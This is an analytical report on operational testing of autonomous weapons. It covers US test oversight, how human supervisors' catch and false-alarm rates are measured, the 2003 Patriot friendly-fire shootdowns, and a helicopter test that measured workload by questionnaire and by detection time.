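# Operational testing of autonomous weapon systems: measuring human-system interaction, supervisor workload and the detection of rare errors

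## What operational testing is, and what the supervisor of an autonomous weapon does

In operational testing, the kind of troops who will use a weapon try it out in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Armed forces do this to find out whether the weapon works in use, since one that meets its specification may not. Autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets once someone has switched them on, are harder to test this way. Forces often field them on the assumption that a human supervisor will notice their mistakes and stop them. In those cases the supervisor is one of the weapon's safety features, so testers need to measure the supervisor as well as the machine. Most of the public evidence on how testers do this comes from the United States.

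### Who tests American weapons, and for what

A new American weapon first goes through developmental testing, which the manufacturer and the government both carry out to give the designers feedback before production or deployment. The government alone conducts operational testing, usually before full-rate production, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Suppose an air-defence gun has software that labels approaching objects as hostile or friendly. In a developmental test, engineers might fly a few hundred targets past its radar and count the wrong labels. In an operational test, a trained crew would use the gun to defend a base while dealing with the radio traffic and lack of sleep that come with the job, and the testers would see whether the crew succeeded.

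The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The Department of Defense's current instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires testers to use trained operators, and allows the contractor's employees to take part only to the extent that they would also help to run the weapon on real missions. These limits on who takes part matter a lot for a supervised weapon, because an engineer who wrote the software knows which of its labels to distrust and would probably catch errors that a soldier who had just finished the standard course would miss.

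Each military department has its own operational test agency (the Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force), which plans and runs the tests and reports directly to the head of the service. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the Director's office) sits above these agencies and is a civilian whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. By its own account, DOT&E approves the test plans, observes the tests, analyses the data independently and reports to Congress. It does this for programs on an oversight list, which shrank from 265 programs to 173 in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). By law, the Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, may take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and may only advise on developmental testing.

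Congress created the post in September 1983, over what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls "vehement objections" from Pentagon leaders. That June, GAO's testimony *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) had warned that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities". Testers had too few aerial targets and too few simulators of enemy electronic warfare. GAO also worried that decision-makers gave test results too little weight, and it found that the data sheets the Pentagon sent to Congress left out results and weaknesses. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) traces the law to reports that the people responsible for acquiring weapons had a conflict of interest because they also oversaw testing. *Fact Sheet*, by the watchdog group POGO, connects the law with the M16 rifles that malfunctioned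 in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

GAO's 1988 report *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* found that tests overseen by the new office, DOT&E, still made weapons look better than they were likely to perform in combat. By 1997, GAO had studied 13 weapons and concluded that DOT&E made tests more thorough and realistic, often over the objections of the services' own testers. For tests of the Longbow version of the Apache attack helicopter, DOT&E insisted that a company flying the older model go through the same exercises. The older helicopters had 34 instances of fratricide (firing on their own side) and the Longbows had none, a difference that testing the Longbow alone could not have shown. But GAO also noted that DOT&E cannot ensure that only weapons with proven results go into full production.

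In its reports, DOT&E mainly judges whether a system is "effective" and "suitable", along with its survivability and lethality where they apply. The 2024 instruction defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in a contested environment. Suitability is the degree to which troops can satisfactorily field the system and sustain its use. The Department of Defense lists fifteen considerations under suitability, including reliability, safety, manpower, training and "human system interface". A supervisor who misses errors should count against a weapon on both measures, since the unit includes its people and suitability includes the interface. However, neither definition mentions catching the system's errors, and the department covers AI-enabled systems in a separate manual.

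### Weapons that wait for approval and weapons that do not

The standard American definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the 2012 version's "human operator" became "operator", but that the newer text defines an operator as a person, so only the wording seems to have changed.

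Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do alone, so a supervised weapon can still be autonomous. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" if operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify potential targets, point them out, rank them, time the shot and steer the munition. The operator's choice has to be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank.

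The supervisor of an autonomous weapon can have one of two jobs. An approver must say yes before each engagement (often called "human in the loop"), while a monitor watches and can say no ("human on the loop"). If the supervisor is distracted and does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one that is only monitored shoots. In practice this difference can disappear, because an approver who says yes to everything offers no more protection than a monitor who pays no attention.

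The categories are also less distinct than they seem. The department counts some "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous because tactics and procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

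Under the directive, autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they select and engage equipment, not people. One argument for the exemption is that a defensive gun that shoots at incoming missiles does not deliberately target people. But the exemption also covers the situations in which supervisors have the least time to act and monitoring matters most.

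More supervisors may soon have a monitoring role. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes an expected move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

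A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted human judgement. The definitions above come from the January 2023 text.

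### One engagement, step by step

Suppose that an operator-supervised gun is guarding an airfield. An object approaches at 200 metres a second, and the radar picks it up 6 kilometres out, 30 seconds away. (The figures are invented, to make the arithmetic easy.)

1. **Detect.** The radar registers the object, and a symbol appears on the supervisor's screen with a speed, a height and a heading. If the radar has missed something, or has made an object out of clutter, the screen may give no hint of it. The supervisor would need another source, such as a second radar or a voice on the radio.
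2. **Classify.** The software labels the object a hostile drone, by which time it is 4 kilometres out. At this step a friendly helicopter can turn into an enemy. The supervisor can catch the mistake by looking at the evidence behind the label, or by knowing something that the software does not, for example that a helicopter is due back about now.
3. **Recommend.** The software selects the object as a target and signals that the gun will fire. The supervisor now has a definite proposal to judge, and may object even if the label is right, say because a fuel depot lies behind the target.
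4. **Time to veto.** The gun must fire by the time the object is 2 kilometres out. The object needs ten seconds to get there, and in those ten seconds the supervisor has to notice the recommendation, check it, decide and press the button.
5. **Fire.** Nobody can recall a shell. With some missiles an operator can still abort in flight, which lengthens the window.

The supervisor has ten seconds to judge a single object, but only two seconds for each if five arrive together. If the software takes five seconds longer to classify a single object, the supervisor has only five seconds left to judge it. An approver has the same time limit, but if the approver doesn't decide in time, the object gets through.

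The supervisor may lack information as well as time. Much of what the supervisor sees comes from the same sensors and software that may have made the mistake, and a screen that shows only the word "hostile" gives no grounds for doubting that label. The directive requires the interface to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements help a supervisor stop the weapon, but the supervisor also needs evidence about the target to know when to stop it.

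A veto can prevent what the Department of Defense calls an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It does not help when the software overlooks a real attacker, because there is no recommendation to veto. Testers have to count those failures separately.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Each recommendation is right or wrong, and the supervisor either stops it or lets it go ahead.

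| | Supervisor stops it in time | Supervisor does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **The system is right** | Correct action stopped | Correct action allowed |

A veto that comes after the shot counts as a miss, however sound the judgement behind it. The two rates each come from one row of the table:

- catch rate = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + errors missed)
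- false-alarm rate = correct actions stopped ÷ (correct actions stopped + correct actions allowed)

If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the error prevalence, or share of recommendations that are wrong, is 1%. Four hypothetical supervisors might perform as follows.

| Supervisor | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct actions stopped (of 990) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
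| Checks each recommendation | 8 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| Vetoes everything | 10 | 990 | 100% | 100% |
| Vetoes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 5 | 495 | 50% | 50% |

A supervisor's catch rate and false-alarm rate have to be judged together, because a supervisor who vetoes every engagement catches every error but leaves the airfield undefended, while one who vetoes nothing raises no falsealarms but catches no errors. The directive was evidently written with the first problem in mind, since it states that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

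Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of a supervisor's performance when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 actions are errors, a supervisor who vetoes nothing makes the right decision 990 times, while one who catches 8 errors and allows 940 correct actions does so only 948 times.

A supervisor who vetoes by coin toss has equal catch and false-alarm rates, because the vetoes have nothing to do with whether the system is right. A supervisor who can tell good recommendations from bad ones has a catch rate well above the false-alarm rate, so a tester needs to measure both rates with the same people under the same conditions. A commander has to decide how many false alarms one caught error is worth, weighing what gets through when a veto wrongly stops the gun from firing against what the gun hits when it should not have fired.

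### Workload, situation awareness and trust

The two rates describe how well a supervisor did without explaining it. For explanations, testers look at the supervisor's state during the task.

Workload is how much of a person's limited attention and effort a task requires. Most people cannot properly check five objects in ten seconds. Too little work can also do harm, because someone who has watched an empty screen for six hours may not be looking when a symbol appears.

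Situation awareness is what a person perceives and understands about the current situation, and what they can predict about how it will develop. The supervisor of the airfield gun sees the symbol, realises that it is on the returning helicopter's route, and expects it to turn towards the runway. A supervisor who fails at any of these steps can let the gun fire at the helicopter.

Trust is the willingness to rely on the system. Testers want it calibrated, meaning that the supervisor relies on the system where it is reliable and checks or overrides it where it is not. Calibration is hard partly because experience with people is a misleading guide to autonomous systems. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) notes that we can safely assume an adult can walk on sand, snow and asphalt, because people have a general method of walking, but that a similar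 assumption about an autonomous system needs evidence. A supervisor who has watched the software label a thousand drones correctly may have learned very little about how it will handle a helicopter.

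## The Patriot air-defence missile in 2003: errors that crews did not catch

Patriot is the US Army's first-line defence against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the software reported an enemy missile that did not exist, and soldiers who could have stopped the engagement believed the report.

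### How Patriot classified tracks, and what its crew did

A Patriot battery's radar tracks each object in the air, and its computer classifies each track as a type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The two people in the battery's control van see the result as a symbol on a screen. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers this signal, but an aircraft whose transponder is broken sends no reply, just like a missile.

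In *Patriot Wars*, an essay for the think tank CNAS, the Army Research Laboratory psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes two operating modes. The crew approves engagements in semi-automatic mode and monitors them in automatic mode, and can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with the results, and Hawley thinks this made it complacent. The results may have been worse than the Army believed. Joseph Cirincione, who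 led a congressional investigation, told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported between two and four intercepts out of 44.

In 2003, Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. Their mission was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to the published summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense.

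### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the second of a pair of Tornados was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. The IFF check brought no reply. They launched a Patriot missile, which struck the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

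The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. Neither explains the difference, and they may have measured from different moments. The inquiry's figure seems better supported, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley gives his figure in passing, in a remark about ballistic missiles. The difference matters because a crew can ask someone else about a track in a minute, provided that the radio works, but probably not in ten seconds.

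It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch, as they would in semi-automatic mode, but the Defense Science Board calls the wartime operating protocol "largely automatic".

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could not engage a track until someone returned a launcher to ready.

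On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley's 2017 essay, the track was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot, and the first launcher to become available fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found an F/A-18 returning to its carrier. UPI (2003) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

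US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report reposted in the AI Incident Database. In Hawley's account, by contrast, they were not looking at the jet at all. Either way, several people at three posts believed there was a missile, and their agreement did not prevent the error. Hawley does not say how much time the tactical director had.

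### What else had gone wrong

The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and the Patriot crew's training was only part of one of them.

The board first blamed the classification criteria. The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a friendly jet on a routine descent could meet them. The board thought that the criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at an aircraft misclassified as a missile.

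Two separate identification failures also contributed to the engagement. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The board concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The battery could also have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

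Poor communications may have caused the missing codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine chose targets by itself. It thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Whoever wrote the return procedures had also not taken into account where the Patriot batteries were.

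The board found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had dealt with generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the clearest evidence that a supervisor could have caught the error, although waiting might have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

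Central Command's inquiry placed more emphasis on the aircraft's role. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the inquiry attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The inquiry found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

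The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. The board also found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. First, the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, but warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

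### Two denominators and a missing number

Hawley (2007) calculates that two of 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board instead compared shootdowns with the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, which gives one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. The board estimated that, with some 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of failure could produce a tragedy.

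Neither figure gives the crews' catch rate. Calculating it would require knowing how many false missiles appeared on their screens and how often the crews held fire because they recognised them as false. The inquiries' published findings explain why two errors got through, but include neither count. There were certainly more than two false tracks. CBS News quotes a US Army report that "various Patriot locations throughout the theater" were identifying ballistic missiles that did not exist, and adds that the computers usually corrected the mistakes themselves. Crews may have rightly doubted dozens of tracks, or the tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide.

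### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the Army had got into this position. He worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at the base and watched crews train.

They traced the problem to Patriot's design. As engineers automated more functions, operators were left with the tasks that had not been automated. Few people asked what those tasks were, whether operators could do them, or how to train for them. Over about 25 years, the job changed from controlling the weapon by hand to supervising a mostly automatic system, but the Army went on selecting, training and assessing crews much as before.

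Training consisted largely of drills. An Army board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Crews who were good at the routines believed they were ready for combat, and their evaluations, which tested the same routines, reinforced that belief. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley added in 2017 that the Army had reduced both its crews' experience and their training after 1991.

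According to an Army lessons-learned briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Hawley does not much blame the soldiers, who he thinks did what the Army had trained them to do. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. By 2017 he had become more pessimistic, and doubted whether any training could make people reliable supervisors of such a system, since they must stay alert for long periods in which nothing happens. (Laboratory experiments on monitoring, which a later section covers, bear on this.)

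### Objections to it

Hawley's team reconstructed the crews' state of mind more than a year after the event, without measurements of trust or workload from the time. They aimed for a broad explanation rather than a step-by-step account of each operator's actions. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, and an investigator later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". But he and two colleagues did not publish a version until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check the prediction.

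The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may not have been especially credulous. Their display showed a symbol for an incoming missile, the aircraft did not answer identification queries, and they had no direct line to anyone with better information. Even a sceptical crew might have fired, in which case better information would have helped more than greater scepticism.

Excessive trust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The commanders had put the launchers on standby because they had lost some confidence in the system, and the tactical director did not intend to fire. He gave an order whose effect depended on a mode setting that he had overlooked. That looks more like a fault in the controls and procedures, though better training might have helped him to remember the setting. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because it found that he had enough evidence to abort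 the missile after launch. Hawley attributes this finding to hindsight bias.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, offers an alternative explanation. If developers hear from operators only in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and the interface is often confusing. Hawley partly agrees. He compares the development process to a waterfall that nobody can climb back up, and complains that most serious evaluation happens when development is nearly complete.

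Distrust also carries a risk, since crews who questioned each symbol might have spared both jets but let a ballistic missile through. Hawley accepts that supervisors can interfere too much, particularly during a mass attack, and does not oppose automation itself. Without a count of correct and incorrect vetoes, nobody can say whether trust or distrust posed the greater risk in 2003. Hawley's claim that crews trusted the system too much is plausible, and the RAF board's findings on training support it, but the evidence does not show how much that trust contributed to the errors.

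### What the Army knew from tests before the war

Pre-war tests had shown that Patriot made this kind of mistake. Hawley (2007) writes that "a series of Patriot operational tests" revealed problems with the classification of tracks. Philip Coyle, Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that in tests with real aircraft and soldiers, crews would have shot down friendly planes if their missiles had been real. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed reports of similar problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of these exercises, a Patriot unit would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s.

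Most of the public evidence, however, consists of brief descriptions by people who had seen the results, without error rates or the number of friendly aircraft in each test. The descriptions often leave unclear whether a crew mistook a friendly jet for an enemy jet or a computer mistook a jet for a missile. Some of the events were training exercises rather than operational tests. The evidence therefore shows that testers had seen misclassification, but not whether they had seen the particular errors that killed the three airmen, or how common those errors were.

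Hawley says that the Army's software upgrades did not fully address the problem and that information about it did not reach operator training or tactics. Coyle thought that the people who ran Patriot knew about the misidentifications but gave priority to hitting targets. The tests that attracted attention shortly before the war were also about hitting targets. In four tests between February and May 2002, PAC-3 missiles destroyed two of their five assigned targets, according to the Arms Control Association.

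Most importantly, Hawley found that no one had ever tested the Army's assumption that operators would compensate for the known weakness in classification. Earlier tests had shown signs of trouble with human performance, but officials usually dismissed these as isolated training issues to fix later, and then mostly failed to fix them. Hawley also criticises his own profession, the Army's specialists in fitting weapons to their operators. They had studied Patriot for 20 years, but their reports never discussed whether crews could supervise it.

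### What a test would have had to include

To find the weakness, testers would have had to present crews with the system's mistakes and count how many they stopped. The events of 2003 suggest what such a test would have needed:

- Crews with the standard training, operating in the mode that they would use in war. The test should run long enough for them to get bored. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".
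- A great many friendly aircraft and very few missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio in Iraq at 4,000 to 1, which would take simulators to reproduce.
- Seeded errors, meaning artificial ones that the testers insert without warning the crew. Some would be friendly jets that the computer labels as missiles, with a silent transponder or missing codes, and others would be tracks with nothing behind them.
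- Real threats mixed in with the errors, so that a crew could not succeed simply by never firing.
- The same errors with and without a working link to battalion headquarters. If crews caught them only with the link, the main problem would be information. If they missed them in both conditions, the testers would look harder at training and the display.

Even this might have missed the F/A-18 problem. Commanders invented the standby arrangement during the war, so no earlier test could have included it unless the testers had let units change their procedures after a simulated accident. Testers would also have had to include the battalion, because the fatal order came from there, not from the van.

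For some years after the war, the Army lacked the equipment for part of this. DOT&E wrote in its report for fiscal year 2005 that evaluating a battalion required simulators that could load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A year later, DOT&E reported that the Army could not robustly evaluate a battalion until it acquired a second simulator, which it expected to have for a test in 2008.

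### What the Army changed

The first changes restricted the crews. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

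In the longer term, the Army wrote new software, PDB-6, to deal with many of the faults that the war had exposed. It also tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, where a larger team would have a better view of the airspace. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

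The operational test of PDB-6 produced poor results. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that the unit arrived without adequate training and that fratricides and the conditions for them were "still all-too-frequent". Testers treated the operators' performance as secondary, relied mostly on questionnaires to assess it, and rewrote test events to work around what the crews could not do. DOT&E found that the software increased the workload of some operators and demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Yet the request to release the software to units mostly left out the human problems.

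Part of the reason was administrative. When a test reveals an equipment fault, the program manager must produce a plan to correct it, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator can report training faults found in a test to the training commands, but it judged that it had no authority to make them act.

Later tests left gaps too. DOT&E reported that the user test of the next version, which ended in July 2010, omitted the phases for sustained operations and for working with other systems. DOT&E had agreed to these and other departures from the plan because the software had changed less than expected. In fiscal year 2017, DOT&E was still recommending that the Army test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. That same year, Hawley wrote that training had not become substantially longer and that incidents like those of 2003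 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

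## An attack-helicopter test: workload measured two ways, and why most tests use only surveys

When the Army tested its new Patriot software after the Iraq war, the testers judged the operators' performance mostly by questionnaire, which was normal practice. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Evaluating Human-System Interactions during Operational Testing*, Thomas, Wojton and colleagues (2017) write that American testers evaluate human-system interaction almost exclusively with surveys, and rarely with the rigour they apply to measures such as a missile's miss distance. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that supports DOT&E. To show what a second kind of measurement can add, they describe an operational test of an attack helicopter in which the testers asked the pilots about their workload and also timed them.

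In the test, a machine flagged possible threats and a person had to check them, which is a large part of a supervisor's job, although the helicopter was not an autonomous weapon and its pilots chose their own targets.

### The test

The helicopter had a new threat-detection aid, a data link that sent information about targets to the cockpit. When the aid detected a potential threat, an icon appeared on a screen. The pilot had to move a cursor over the icon and select it to read what the aid had found.

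Pilots flew 22 missions to find and destroy threats, with two helicopters per mission and two pilots in each helicopter. The testers varied whether the aid was available and whether there were few threats or many (the paper does not give the numbers). Some missions took place at night, so the analysis also accounted for the time of day.

Only ten pilots took part, and most flew seven or eight missions. The testers reshuffled the teams at random so that one unusually good team could not distort the results. They chose the mix of missions with a D-optimal design, which looks for the set of trials that will estimate the effects most precisely for a given number of trials. The mix was still uneven, with 14 missions flown with the aid and eight without it.

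The helicopter's targeting software recorded how long the team took to find its first threat in each of the 22 missions, measured from when the helicopters reached the combat area to when the team locked on. After each mission, the pilots also filled in the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about their workload.

### What the NASA-TLX asks, and where it can mislead

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) is a workload questionnaire that dates from 1988. Its six items are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they performed. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and in this test it was the plain average of the six ratings. Researchers used the questionnaire in more than 1,600 studies over about 20 years. People who complete it twice tend to get similar scores, with a correlation of 0.83.

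Thomas and colleagues list five ways any survey can go wrong. It can leave out part of the population, draw an unrepresentative sample by chance, miss people who do not respond, ask confusing or biased questions, or get careless or untruthful answers. They worry less about the first two problems when the respondents are military operators, who have similar training and work in similar organisations.

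The NASA-TLX also has weaknesses in its design. A pilot gives one set of ratings for a whole mission, so the ratings can miss a frantic minute in an otherwise quiet hour. Pilots differ in what they mean by a 30, and no point on the scale marks where a person becomes overloaded. The frustration and performance items partly reflect how the mission went, so a pilot who has just spent a long time failing to find anything may give high ratings for that reason alone.

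Four pilots on each of 22 missions should have produced 88 questionnaires, but the testers collected only 74. Thomas and colleagues attribute the gap to the pilots' choice or confusion and to operational factors. By their counts for each condition, 10 of the 14 missing questionnaires were from night missions, although those missions should have produced only 32 of the 88. This gap may matter because pilots rated their workload about 7.6 points lower at night than by day, which is surprising given that earlier tests had suggested that some flying tasks are harder in the dark. The night missions may have been easier for some other reason, or the pilots who had the hardest nights may have skipped the questionnaire.

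### What the testers found

To protect sensitive information, Thomas and colleagues published the detection times only as the number of standard deviations from the average. In the table below, positive values are slower than average and negative values are faster. The numbers in brackets are the standard deviations within each condition.

| | Missions | Questionnaires | Mean NASA-TLX score | Mean time to first detection |
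|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No aid, few threats** | 4 | 16 | 24.88 (11.88) | +1.51 (1.28) |
| **No aid, many threats** | 4 | 12 | 17.67 (8.00) | −0.64 (0.38) |
| **Aid, few threats** | 8 | 24 | 23.25 (7.92) | −0.35 (0.70) |
| **Aid, many threats** | 6 | 22 | 22.36 (7.97) | −0.11 (0.31) |

Without the aid, pilots rated their workload about 7 points higher when there were few threats than when there were many, and teams took about two standard deviations longer to find the first threat. With the aid, the number of threats made little difference to either measure. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor (the number of threats) depends on another (the aid). The interaction was statistically significant at the 1% level for both measures.

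Thomas and colleagues conclude that the aid helped pilots manage their workload when there were few threats, but made detection harder when there were many. The reason may be that icons cluttered the screen when there were many threats, and pilots found it easier to look out of the window than to investigate each icon. This explanation is based on pilots' comments, as the testers did not interview them systematically. Thomas and colleagues suggest that pilots might turn the aid off or ignore it in those conditions.

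The authors trust the result because two different methods produced it. Measuring one thing by several methods is called triangulation, and it works because each method has different errors. A pilot can report effort but may misremember the mission. Data from the targeting software don't depend on the pilot's memory, but they don't measure effort. If both methods give the same result, an error in only one of them is unlikely to explain it. Triangulation also reduces the risk of mistaking chance for an effect. Testers commonly accept a 20% risk of finding an effect where none exists. Two independent measures would both make that error in only 4% of such cases.

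Thomas and colleagues also describe other forms of triangulation, in which testers draw on several sources of data, have several people analyse the data independently, or compare several theories of what happened. Testers rarely check whether independent observers agree about what they saw. They also need interviews, because measurements can reveal that pilots switch off a system when they distrust it, but not why they distrust it.

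### Was it workload?

The two measures support each other only if both reflect workload, and it is doubtful that detection time does. It is used on the assumption that busy people take longer to finish a task, as a pilot might take longer over a checklist in an emergency. But the number of threats in this test varied, while a checklist always has the same number of items.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a team has a 5% chance per minute of spotting any particular threat, independently of the others. With *n* threats in the area, the team will take about 1/(0.05 × *n*) minutes on average to find the first, which is 10 minutes for two threats and 2.5 minutes for eight. The team works equally hard each minute in both cases, but its first detection comes four times as fast with eight threats because there are more to find. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that threats are harder to detect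 when there are fewer of them, but they do not apply the point to their measure.

This arithmetic can also produce the interaction without any change in workload. An aid that shows pilots where to look replaces much of the search, so the number of threats matters less. Detection time depends more on how quickly the pilots investigate an icon and lock on.

It helps to look at what the aid itself changed, which follows from the averages in the table above:

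| Change when pilots had the aid | NASA-TLX score | Time to first detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Few threats** | −1.6 points | −1.86 standard deviations |
| **Many threats** | +4.7 points | +0.53 standard deviations |

With few threats, teams found the first one much faster with the aid, but their workload ratings fell by only 1.6 points out of 100, far less than expected if a lighter workload had made them faster. With many threats, pilots reported about 8 points more workload with the aid, after adjusting for the time of day and each pilot's rating habits. The teams were only slightly slower, and that difference could easily be chance, even by the lenient 20% standard. On a graph, the two measures show similar interactions between the aid and the number of threats, but the workload interaction comes mainly from higher ratings when threats were many, and the time interaction mainly from faster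 detection when they were few.

The abstract attributes the effect to workload, but the accompanying slides say that the aid was more effective with fewer targets and add "Not due to workload". The slides' account fits the data better.

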